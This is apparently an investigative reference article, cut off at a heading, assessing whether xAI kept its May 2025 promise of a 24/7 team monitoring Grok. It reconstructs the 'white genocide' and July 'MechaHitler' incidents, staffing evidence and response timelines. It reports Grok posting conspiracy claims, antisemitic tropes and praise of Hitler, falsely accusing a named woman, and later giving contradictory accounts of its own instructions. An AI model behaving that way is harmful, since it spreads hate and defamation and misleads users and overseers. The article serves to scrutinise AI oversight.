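# xAI's promised 24/7 human monitoring team for Grok

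## What xAI promised in May 2025 and what would count as keeping it

In May 2025 the AI company xAI said it was setting up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers from its chatbot, Grok, that its automated systems had missed. These systems are software that checks or blocks answers without human review. The day before, Grok had spent hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and television. Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler, an episode covered in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

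Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, formerly called Twitter. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. The name changed again in October, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

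Grok has its own app and website, but the trouble in May 2025 came from @grok, its account on X. Users tag @grok under a post, often with a question like "is this accurate?", and the account replies publicly, usually in under 450 characters according to PolitiFact. Anyone reading the thread can see and screenshot a bad answer.

@grok's output depends partly on its system prompt, the instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user's message. Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour because it doesn't require retraining the model. It is also crude, since one careless line can affect every conversation at once.

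### The incident of May 14

According to xAI, someone changed @grok's system prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began replying to unrelated posts with comments about South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked about the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a statistic and then discussed farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer", in a reply reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* A user who posted a photo of a grassy landscape and asked where it was got a similar reply, one of several cases in Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

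People outside xAI raised the alarm. PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credit Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, who posted examples that Wednesday. CNBC reported that users had noticed by that afternoon. xAI has never said when its staff found out, so they may have raised the alarm internally before then, but there is no public sign that they did.

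The replies stopped within hours of the outcry. Toler posted that X had "fixed it", and most of the offending posts were deleted. CNBC found that by Thursday morning Grok was denying that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject, although it had told CNBC the opposite the day before.

The fault's duration is less certain than the coverage suggests. If the change took effect at 6:15 AM Eastern, as xAI said, and Grok was still producing the replies "all afternoon", as 404 Media reported, the fault lasted at least about six hours. It may have lasted longer, because The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants* dated the first replies to Tuesday, May 13, before the time xAI gave, and Axios mentioned screenshots from "the past few days" that it could not verify. xAI gave the only precise start time, and nobody outside the company can check it.

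On Thursday, May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the prompt change that it also blamed for the South Africa replies, according to the article *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The Decoder thought this plausible because the altered prompt reportedly included a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". If xAI is right, the change was still affecting some answers a day after the South Africa replies had stopped.

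xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted, and then posted a statement on the evening of May 15, Pacific time. (It was already May 16 in Europe, hence the later date in some reports.) The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its "internal policies and core values". It did not say who had made it. The phrase "rogue employee", which made it into the headline of CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*, came from a reply that Grok itself posted under the statement.

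It was the second such explanation in three months. In February, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". By that account, xAI relied on members of the public to find faults before it fixed them, and a monitoring team ought to improve on that.

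### Three pledges

xAI's first pledge in the May statement was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so that anyone could read and comment on every change. xAI said it would do this from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI's second promise was to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its existing code review process "was circumvented in this incident".

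Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quoted the third promise in full. xAI was "putting in place a 24/7 monitoring team" whose job was "to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that are not caught by automated systems". xAI's reason was "so we can respond faster if all other measures fail".

The first two pledges address only bad answers caused by unreviewed edits to the prompt. But a reviewer can approve a bad prompt, and a company can change a chatbot's behaviour through training without touching the prompt. The Decoder pointed to tests from April in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Only the third pledge, the monitoring team, would cover bad answers whatever their cause.

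The monitoring team is also the hardest promise to check. Anyone can look at GitHub and see whether the prompts are there, but outsiders can't see whether a private company has people on a monitoring rota unless the company or its workers talk about it. Few people with the standing to ask have done so. On July 21, 2025, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitic posts. In their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), they asked which checks on prompt changes xAI had enacted since May, but they did not ask about the monitoring team.

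### What the third pledge commits xAI to

xAI described a backstop. The team would come in once the software had missed something and "all other measures" had failed, so its job was to shorten incidents. Grok producing another terrible answer would not, by itself, show that xAI had broken this promise. Grok producing terrible answers for many hours with nobody stepping in would be much stronger evidence.

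The pledge does not use the word "human", but it is safe to infer that xAI meant a team of people, because the team was supposed to handle what automated systems missed. The May incident also shows why people might help. Many of the replies were measured in tone and referred to courts and official data, so a filter checking each reply separately for slurs or threats could well have passed them. A person reading a page of @grok's output would have quickly noticed that the same subject kept appearing under unrelated questions.

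xAI's wording left unclear what the team was supposed to do. xAI called it a "monitoring" team, which suggests people who read Grok's answers and look for trouble, but gave it the task of responding, which could mean waiting for complaints. CNBC took the first view and described a team responsible for around-the-clock monitoring of the chatbot's responses. The Decoder's paraphrase, a team to respond more quickly to questionable outputs, is closer to the second.

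"Putting in place" implies that work had begun or was about to, but xAI also gave no date for finishing. Most outlets reported the team as a plan. CNBC wrote that xAI "will create" it, and Platformer wrote that xAI would hire one, "assuming xAI actually follows through". A few reported that the team already existed. The Day After AI's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Controversy Sparks New Oversight After Unauthorized "White Genocide" Responses* stated that xAI "has established" a dedicated team, and the summary in Fast Feed's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* said that xAI had "also created" one. Both were describing the same xAI statement as the other outlets, so neither is evidence that the team existed.

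xAI left out nearly everything else that would make the promise easy to verify. It gave no headcount and named no one in charge. It set no target for response times and offered no public reporting on what the team caught. Nor did it say whether the members would be new hires or existing staff with an extra duty. On scope it was more generous, perhaps without meaning to be: the incident concerned the bot on X, but the pledge covers "Grok's answers" without restricting them to X.

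### Five tests

Given wording this loose, it helps to fix in advance what keeping the promise would look like:

1. The team exists.
2. It covers all hours.
3. It notices faults before outsiders do.
4. It has the authority to stop the bot.
5. It acts quickly.

xAI is plainly committed to the first. What counts is a group of people with this specific duty. Staff who label Grok's answers for training would not qualify unless xAI had also given them the job of catching live incidents, and neither would engineers who happen to be awake when something goes wrong. The missing deadline does buy xAI some time. Still, the antisemitic posts of July 8 came 54 days after the statement, and a company with more than a thousand employees could have put together at least a makeshift rota by then, even if permanent hires took longer.

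The promise of "24/7" monitoring also commits xAI to coverage at all hours, which implies a minimum team size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty throughout takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Night coverage matters in practice because xAI said the May change was made in the middle of the night in California, when a team working office hours would have been off duty.

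It is reasonable to expect the team to notice faults before users do, though xAI's wording does not quite guarantee it. A team that only answered complaints could claim to be responding to incidents, as promised, but "monitoring" would be an odd name for that work. It would also add little to what xAI already had, since X users were the first to spot the problem in both February and May, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. On a network that size, it would be unfair to expect the team to find every bad reply before any user does, so a fair test would cover only faults that repeat across many public replies for an hour or more.

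xAI said nothing about authority, so the fourth test is an expectation as well. Stopping the bot might mean restoring an earlier prompt, switching off replies or taking @grok offline altogether. There was a precedent for acting decisively. When Google's Gemini produced absurd historical images in early 2024, the senior vice president in charge paused the feature and then explained and apologised, as DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recalled. Few companies would hand that decision to a junior employee on a night shift. It would be enough for the person on shift to be able to wake someone who could make it, provided that person picked up the phone.

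xAI's promise about speed is somewhere between a commitment and an expectation. The company said it would respond "faster" without saying faster than what, though the natural reading is faster than in May. Response time consists of time to detection (how long xAI takes to notice a fault after it begins) and time to containment (how long xAI then takes to stop it). Nobody outside xAI can separate the two for May, but together they took at least six hours, counting from the start time xAI gave, and possibly much longer.

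That is a lenient test, and a later incident that took longer would fail it. Passing it would prove less than it seems to, because xAI could fix problems quickly after a public outcry even before it promised a monitoring team. In February it said it had reverted the bad prompt immediately once users complained, and in May the replies stopped within hours of the outcry. A shorter gap between the start of a fault and the moment somebody at xAI noticed it would point to a working team.

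## Evidence on whether the team existed

The public evidence on whether xAI set up its monitoring team is indirect. It consists of general claims by xAI about monitoring, former employees' accounts of who handled safety, and a few job adverts. An account from someone who had worked on the team, or a document giving its name and hours, would be stronger proof. Together, the available sources suggest that engineers monitored Grok as part of their ordinary work and that their colleagues had no separate team to call. This is an inference about a private company, and a small rota could have existed without appearing in these sources.

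### What xAI said about monitoring

xAI had an obvious occasion to mention the team in July 2025. On July 12, four days after @grok's antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts peaked, the company published a long account of what had gone wrong. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that @grok's "performance and behavior are monitored by technical staff" and that feedback from X users was "a significant help to monitoring". The copy of the account on one third-party website contains no mention of a 24/7 team or of the promise made in May.

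"Technical staff" probably means engineers, since AI companies commonly use "member of technical staff" as a job title for engineers and researchers. If so, the people who built @grok were also monitoring it, which could work well. Many software companies have engineers take turns being on call at night in case something breaks. A similar rota, with an explicit duty to catch bad answers, would pass the first two of the five tests (that the team exists and that it covers all hours). But xAI didn't mention hours. On-call engineers also usually rely on automated alerts to wake them, so they would not be woken for incidents that automated systems miss.

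xAI's silence about the team is hard to interpret. If people had been on duty on July 8, xAI would have had a reason to say so, because it had offered the team as a reassurance eight weeks earlier. It would also have had a reason not to, because mentioning the team would have raised the question of why its members hadn't stopped the posts sooner.

The repairs that xAI listed are more informative. The company had deleted the faulty instructions, tested the system again, and added new pre-release processes and "observability systems", software that records what a program is doing so that engineers can spot faults. If a monitoring team had just failed, xAI would probably have announced some change to it, such as more staff or a new rule about whom to alert. The list included no such change, which is moderate evidence that xAI's defences did not include a monitoring team at the time, though the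 list may not have been complete.

xAI made a broader claim that August. In its *Risk Management Framework*, which sets out how the company handles serious dangers from its models, xAI (2025) wrote that it "monitors public interaction with Grok, observing and rapidly responding" to risks. That sounds a lot like the May promise, but the risks in question are the ones the framework covers, chiefly malicious use and loss of control. On malicious use, xAI's main concern was events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

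In a second, more relevant passage, xAI wrote that it watches its models' responses so that it can react quickly to signs of untruthfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of the July posts might count as sycophancy, since xAI blamed them on instructions that led @grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

Neither passage establishes that people did the monitoring. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI used the same verb for software, describing AI-powered filters that "monitor user conversations" for content related to biological and chemical weapons. It also wrote that it places Grok on public platforms such as X so that the public can comment and give feedback. That is sensible, since X's users will see far more of Grok's replies than any team could. But the third test is whether xAI notices faults before outsiders do, and in both documents xAI treated outsiders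 as one of its ways of finding them.

xAI also wrote in the framework that it assigns "risk owners" to deal with identified risks, but it didn't name them. It said it might temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Offensive replies on X would fall well short of that threshold.

In its framework dated August 20, 2025, xAI claimed that it monitored Grok on X, but the framework does not show what monitoring was in place six weeks earlier, on July 8.

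SpaceX had a different reason to describe its safeguards when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, because a company can be sued if its prospectus leaves out something important about its business or risks. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, warned that Grok's output might be harmful or illegal and that flaws "may not be easily detectable". It also said that the company devotes "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its AI but may not find every problem in advance.

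Those warnings do not describe any staff who review Grok's answers. The omission is slightly more notable because SpaceX did refer to "monitoring, and incident response protocols" when it warned about cyberattacks. It is still weak evidence, because lawyers write risk warnings to protect the company if things go wrong and have little reason to include reassuring detail. It may matter as much that SpaceX told investors, more generally, that it was still giving xAI the management structure, controls and procedures of a larger organisation, and that many of those steps were incomplete.

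### Who could have done the work

The most detailed account of xAI's safety staff is Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, published in the Washington Post in early 2026. It drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

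The AI safety team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok's help. Nothing in the Post's reporting suggests that xAI had also asked it to catch bad replies on X, so the team's small size does not prove that xAI broke its promise. Round-the-clock monitoring takes at least five people, so the team could not have provided it alone, even if its members had done nothing else. If a monitoring team existed, most of its members must have come from elsewhere in the company.

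xAI had plenty of other people. Its human data team oversaw hundreds of AI tutors, who label Grok's answers so that engineers can improve the model. It was still that large a year later, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported a change of leader. The tutors already read Grok's output for a living, and a rota would have needed only a handful of them. X also had its own safety staff, who dealt with harmful posts on the network where @grok was publishing. A shortage of staff would therefore be a poor excuse for not setting up the team, and it also can't be the reason for thinking that xAI didn't.

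The tutors were not an ideal choice, however. Three of the Post's sources said xAI at first told people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. That rule had changed by the summer of 2025. Skipping such material may make sense when preparing training data, but people watching for incidents need to look at the answers the tutors were told to skip. xAI could have given a few tutors separate instructions. The Post's article contains no sign that it did, but the reporters were investigating sexual content and may never have asked about a monitoring rota.

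Engineers are the more likely candidates, given xAI's phrase "technical staff". Siddiqui and colleagues reported that work at xAI regularly ran into nights and weekends after Musk returned to the company in the spring of 2025, and that some employees were advised not to take holidays in late spring or early summer. Engineers may well have been in the building at most hours of the night. They could plausibly have responded to a crisis informally, but the first test requires that they had a specific duty to do so.

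Two sources told the Post that safety teams at X found it difficult to work out which xAI team to contact with concerns about Grok. This is the Post's most useful finding on whether the monitoring team existed, though the Post reports it in a single sentence.

This is stronger evidence than the size of the AI safety team because it bears on the job xAI had promised to do. A team that responds to incidents needs to hear about them, and X's safety staff were among the people most likely to have incidents to report. They worked for a company xAI owned and dealt with harmful content on the network where Grok's replies appeared. If xAI had a 24/7 team for bad Grok answers, one would expect it to tell them before anyone else how to contact that team. The team could have existed without their knowledge, but it would have lacked one of its best sources of information.

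The finding rests on two anonymous sources, and the Post did not say exactly when the difficulty arose or how long it lasted. The surrounding passage concerns Grok's sexualised edits of people's photographs, including a June 2025 post about them that drew more than 27 million views. Staff worried about a feature that worked as designed might have wanted a product manager with the power to change it, rather than a monitoring team. Even so, a working monitoring team could have told them whom to contact next. X's safety staff also repeatedly warned management about the image tools in meetings and messages, so they were willing to raise problems.

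The Post described a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December 2025, at about the time xAI was adding image editing to X. This matters for the fourth test, authority to stop the bot, because these leaders were natural people for a night shift to call. It has no bearing on whether a rota existed in July.

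Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, xAI began recruiting more people for the AI safety team and advertised other safety jobs. One of those jobs was to develop machine-learning models that "detect and remediate violative content", which would involve improving the automated systems rather than stepping in when they failed.

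### What the job adverts add

The xAI job advert that most closely matches the promised team is for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas. The manager would lead analysts who monitor and act on content and behaviour that breaks the company's terms of service, "escalating as needed". xAI wanted the manager to work either Tuesday to Saturday or Sunday to Thursday, so two managers, one on each schedule, would cover all seven days.

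Most of the listed work is policing users. The analysts train Grok as a tool for enforcing the terms of service. They also process appeals, presumably from users who object to a decision against them. xAI said the manager's work would affect the safety of both Grok and X, and an analyst might well see a hateful reply from @grok. But xAI did not list monitoring Grok's answers for faults among the duties, or mention any power to switch @grok off.

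The advert is undated, which limits its value further. It uses xAI's old name and lists X among the company's products, so xAI probably wrote it between buying X in March 2025 and changing its name in July 2026. Applications had closed by October 2026. If the job dates from early in that period, xAI may have had a team doing related work before July 8. If it dates from 2026, it could be part of the recruitment drive that followed the image scandal.

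Weekend shifts don't imply night shifts. xAI gave no hours for the Bastrop job, but it did for a job on a neighbouring team that handles law enforcement matters. That posting, *Analyst, Law Enforcement Response Team*, appeared under the company's later name, SpaceXAI, and offered the same two weekly patterns, with shifts that might start as early as 6am or finish as late as 8pm. If Safety Operations kept similar hours, nobody would have been on duty between 8pm and 6am. xAI said the bad change in May 2025 took effect in the middle of the night and the one in July at about 11pm Pacific time. On that schedule, both faults would have begun when nobody was on duty, whether the team worked on California or Texas time.

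### Who asked about the team

Members of Congress missed a good opportunity to settle the matter in July 2025, when they wrote to Musk without mentioning the monitoring team. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, they requested written answers by August 11. They blamed gaps in xAI's "pre-deployment development and review process", and most of their questions were about what the company did before releasing an update.

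Their first question was broader and covered the processes xAI followed to reduce the risk of its models promoting hate speech. A full answer would have included any monitoring team. But xAI could have given an answer that looked adequate by discussing training data and testing, without mentioning who watched Grok after release. A direct question about who was on duty overnight and whether they could turn Grok off would have been harder to avoid.

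In May 2026, as SpaceX was preparing its share sale, Guidelight AI Standards and several other AI safety groups published a letter to prospective investors. Guidelight is a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. According to WIRED, the groups cited the "white genocide" episode among xAI's safety failures and asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, and to publish a safety and governance plan if so. WIRED's report on the letter does not mention the 24/7 team, which xAI had promised in response to the "white genocide" episode.

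The letter also shows how the Post's staffing figure can be applied too broadly when others repeat it. In WIRED's summary, xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety as of January. The Post gave that number for the AI safety team alone, and for most of 2025. It also reported that senior leaders had other safety responsibilities and that recruitment began after the image scandal. The figure therefore doesn't show that xAI had nobody available to monitor Grok.

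Adler told WIRED that commercial labs are under pressure to handle safety issues quickly, but that some kinds of problem can't be dealt with "on a just-in-time basis". This may help explain why safety specialists have paid the promise so little attention. A team that steps in after the chatbot has started posting is a just-in-time measure, and people who want xAI to do more work before release have little reason to press for it. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment.

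## How fast xAI reacted to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

The July 8 incident was the first serious test of whatever monitoring xAI had set up by July 2025. A faulty update to @grok went live late on July 7, and xAI switched the bot off just over 16 hours later. According to xAI, staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8, and @grok then stayed online for at least another three hours. Times below are Pacific unless stated otherwise.

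### What Grok posted

The best-known thread began when a user asked @grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and hinted that her surname explained it. None of this was true. The name came from a troll account, and NPR found what appears to be the same video in a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. When users asked about the surname, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews, then recommended Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the supposed problem. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok approvingly described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

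Other users got Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" or to write violent rape narratives. Writing in Polish, it swore at Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and insulted his wife.

Users goaded Grok into many of these replies. *No, Grok, No*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply. But some of the trouble would have been obvious to anyone at xAI who read the conversations. CBS News found that Grok several times admitted misidentifying the woman and then went back to antisemitic comments about "Steinberg", sometimes in the same conversation.

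### Warning signs before the update

The first antisemitic replies came before the faulty update. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". On Saturday, according to Fast Company (2025), Grok told a user that learning about Hollywood's "subversive tropes" ruins films. When another user asked which group was responsible, Grok pointed to "Jewish executives".

On July 6, TechCrunch covered the exchange in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) and asked xAI for comment. Grok was still defending its claims about Hollywood on July 7, in a post that MobileSyrup reproduced. Even if the article went up in the last minute of July 6, a reporter had asked xAI about an antisemitic trope at least 39 hours before the company switched @grok off.

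These replies were much milder than the ones that followed. Grok attributed some of the claims to "critics", and Mowshowitz conceded that a determined defender could say it was reporting other people's views. xAI could reasonably have left the bot online, but a monitoring team should have noticed the replies and watched the account more closely, particularly when the company was about to change Grok again.

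### The sixteen hours

xAI's account of July 12 gives three times. The update went live at about 11 PM on July 7. "On the morning of July 8", in the passage that Willison (2025) copied out the same day, xAI "observed undesired responses and immediately began investigating". At about 3:13 PM it disabled @grok. The update was therefore live for 16 hours and 13 minutes.

Time to detection and time to containment must add up to that total. The only uncertainty is where in the "morning" the line between them falls, and xAI has never given an hour. Moving it earlier makes xAI look quicker to notice the fault but slower to stop it:

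| If xAI noticed at | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1 hour | 15 hours 13 minutes |
| 6 AM | 7 hours | 9 hours 13 minutes |
| 9 AM | 10 hours | 6 hours 13 minutes |
| Noon | 13 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |

The midnight row is included for completeness. A corporate apology is unlikely to describe 1 AM as "the morning", and xAI would have had good reason to publicize it if staff had caught the fault within an hour or two. If "the morning" means 6 AM to noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours and containment took roughly 3 to 9.

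Press reports show when outsiders noticed the problem, but they can't show when xAI's staff did. At 7:53 AM, Fortune published an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) about complaints that Grok had tilted to the right. The "Steinberg" thread also began that morning, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*. Mediaite gave no time zone, but if it meant Eastern time, the thread started before 9 AM Pacific, more than six hours before the switch-off.

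The Guardian published its story on Grok's rants about Polish politics at 12:09 PM, according to the timestamp on a repost, Trending Pulse News' *Musk’s Grok AI bot generates expletive-laden rants to questions on Polish politics* (2025). xAI turned the bot off three hours and four minutes later, so the problem was public for at least that long before the shutdown. This minimum doesn't rely on xAI's own account.

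Polish outlets may have been even quicker. The OECD's *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025) lists eight Polish press reports dated July 8. July 8 ended in Poland at 3 PM Pacific, so if the dates are right, all eight appeared while @grok was still running.

Grok's replies stopped in two steps. At about 3 PM, by Czopek's timings, Grok was calling its Hitler post "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". The Verge reported in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that the bot then stopped answering in text and replied only with images. Later the images stopped as well. xAI did not mention the image-only stage, so the 3:13 PM time it gave may refer to the end of either the text replies or the images.

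xAI published a statement at about 4 PM, less than an hour after the switch-off. In May it had taken more than a day.

### How long the posts stayed up

For part of the afternoon, xAI was apparently deleting individual posts but had not yet disabled @grok, which could still write more. CBS News reported that Grok disowned the Hitler post after somebody had deleted it, and Czopek's timing of the retraction means the deletion happened by about 3 PM.

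xAI was slow to remove the posts. CNN's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* found that many of the antisemitic posts were still up on Tuesday afternoon. On Wednesday evening, Zahn (2025) reported for ABC News, in *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed*, that still only "some" had gone. Notes from Poland reported that one obscene post about Tusk drew more than 880,000 views before it disappeared.

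The deletions also make it harder to check xAI's timeline. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than 180,000 public conversation threads involving @grok from March to early October 2025. These could help identify the first bad reply after 11 PM, but they will lack any posts that xAI removed before the researchers collected them, and those are likely to include the worst.

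### Was July slower than May?

By the simplest comparison, xAI reacted more slowly in July than in May. Grok's South Africa replies in May lasted at least six hours from the start time xAI gave, while the antisemitic posts in July lasted more than 16 hours. The May replies would have had to continue until about 7:30 PM on May 14 to last as long.

The comparison with May is difficult, though, because xAI blamed the same May prompt change for Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll on May 15. If that is right, the May fault lasted more than 20 hours in some form. July looks worse than May if one counts only the obvious symptom, but somewhat better if one counts everything xAI attributed to the May change. Neither count shows the clear improvement one would hope for from a new team meant to "respond faster".

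### The night shift

The timing of the update is the most damaging fact for xAI. The fault began at 11 PM and ran through the night, when only a 24/7 team would have been on duty. Monitoring is also most useful in the hours after a change. xAI has not claimed that anyone looked at @grok's replies before morning.

The faulty version of @grok probably produced posts overnight that monitors could have seen. At 11 PM in California it is 8 AM in Warsaw, so Polish users had the faulty version for a whole working day before most Californians got to work, and the eight Polish reports suggest that they used it. Some of the Polish posts may have come before the update, since July 8 began in Poland at 3 PM Pacific on July 7, but it seems unlikely that all of them did. American users alone might have produced little overnight, since most were asleep and the fault showed only when people provoked the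 bot.

The language barrier is a partial excuse for xAI. A small team in California might have had nobody who read Polish, and obscenities in a foreign language are easy to miss. But X offers machine translation, and Grok itself can translate. A team responsible for "Grok's answers" on a worldwide network would need some way to read the ones that weren't in English.

### Who told xAI?

In its July 8 statement, xAI wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and that "thanks to the millions of users on X" it could quickly identify where training needed improvement. This wording suggests that outsiders alerted xAI to the problem, as in February and May. Reuters' report, *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI*, also says the posts were removed after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group.

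I would not put much weight on the wording. "Since being made aware" is a stock phrase, and xAI thanked users for helping to improve its training in general, not for their part in this incident. Four days later xAI wrote that "we observed" the responses, which sounds more like staff found them on their own. But staff could have seen them because a user sent a link, and xAI did not explain what led it to look. The two statements are consistent with each other and with xAI having learned of the problem from its users.

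### What can be said for xAI

xAI's best defence is that the situation got much worse during the day. The timestamps partly support this. The early-morning Fortune article was about partisan bias, and Mediaite's covered the surname posts without mentioning Hitler. The far-right figures who egged Grok on arrived after the "Steinberg" thread had attracted attention. xAI wrote that it disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage", which fits an afternoon surge. The very worst posts may have been possible for only a few hours before the switch-off.

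This partly excuses xAI for not shutting Grok down at 8 AM, but it does less to excuse the hours after that. The first "Steinberg" reply was already antisemitic, and by noon the international press was covering the Polish rants. A monitoring team loses most of its usefulness if it waits for the worst posts before acting.

xAI can also say that it began work immediately. What it described, however, was mostly diagnosis. Staff ran "multiple ablations", which means removing instructions one at a time to see which of them causes a behaviour, and identified three lines as the culprits. This is a sensible way to find a cause, but a poor reason to leave a bot online. xAI could have switched @grok off first and experimented afterwards, or undone the previous night's update as the obvious suspect. Its account leaves unclear how much of this testing took place before 3:13 PM. Either way, for at least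 three hours, the people who knew about the problem either lacked the authority to stop the bot or chose not to.

xAI also publicly switched Grok off the same day. In May, it had apparently fixed the prompt while the bot kept running. This time, xAI was willing to take its flagship product offline even though the major launch of Grok 4 was the next day, July 9.

### A fault or the product?

xAI blamed the incident on old instructions that the update had accidentally added to the ones @grok normally received. They told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the result was a bot that echoed whatever hatred it found in a thread.

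If this is right, the incident was an almost perfect case for the promised team, because only somebody watching Grok's output could have caught it. The instructions came in through the surrounding code, so somebody reading the system prompt on GitHub would not have seen them, and a rule requiring review of prompt edits might not have applied.

Many observers instead suspected a line that xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt on July 6, the date given in JNS's *Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. The line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. xAI removed it on Tuesday, which suggests that its staff suspected it too. Mowshowitz doubted that the line alone could have caused the posts and thought additional training was a more likely explanation. Both prompt-based theories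 are hard to reconcile with the first Hollywood reply, which Grok posted on July 5, before either change.

xAI had deliberately sought some of this behavior. Musk had spent weeks complaining that Grok was too deferential to the media and had invited users to submit "politically incorrect" facts for training. A monitor on shift who saw Grok blame "Jewish executives" would have had to decide whether that was a malfunction or the improvement Musk had just announced, and a junior employee could easily have decided to leave it alone. Musk responded to the episode with "Never a dull moment on this platform".

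This might explain why nobody intervened over the weekend, but not why xAI left the bot up once it was praising Hitler, since no published instruction invited that. It also means that a team could have existed, seen the early warnings and done nothing because nobody had told its members what counted as a bad answer. Users would have had trouble telling that failure apart from the lack of a team.

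### What xAI promised next

xAI apologised on July 12 for what it called "horrific behavior", in words quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Of the repairs it listed, the "additional observability systems" bear most directly on the May promise.

Observability software could have helped xAI contain the problem faster on July 8. If engineers had been able to see the exact text @grok was receiving, they might have found the stray instructions in minutes without running experiments. It is less clear that the software would have sped up detection, because @grok's replies recommending Hitler were already public and could be noticed without better logs.

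The new systems might also include alarms that wake an engineer when the bot's output changes, which would help late at night. But the alarms would also be automated, and xAI had promised that the human team would catch what automated systems missed.

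## How xAI responded to later Grok incidents

Users quickly found two faults in Grok 4, which xAI launched on July 9, 2025. It sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before giving its view on a contested subject. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme.

In a statement that Willison reproduced on July 15, xAI wrote that it had "spotted" these issues and "immediately investigated & mitigated" them. It said it had edited the system prompt and published the changes on GitHub, and that it was "actively monitoring". "Immediately" is generous, since the Associated Press had quoted Willison on the Musk searches by July 12, about three days before the statement. Still, neither fault was an emergency, and a few days is a respectable time to fix such flaws. "Actively monitoring" probably meant a routine check that the new prompt worked. xAI did not say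 who was monitoring or at what hours.

### The French Holocaust post

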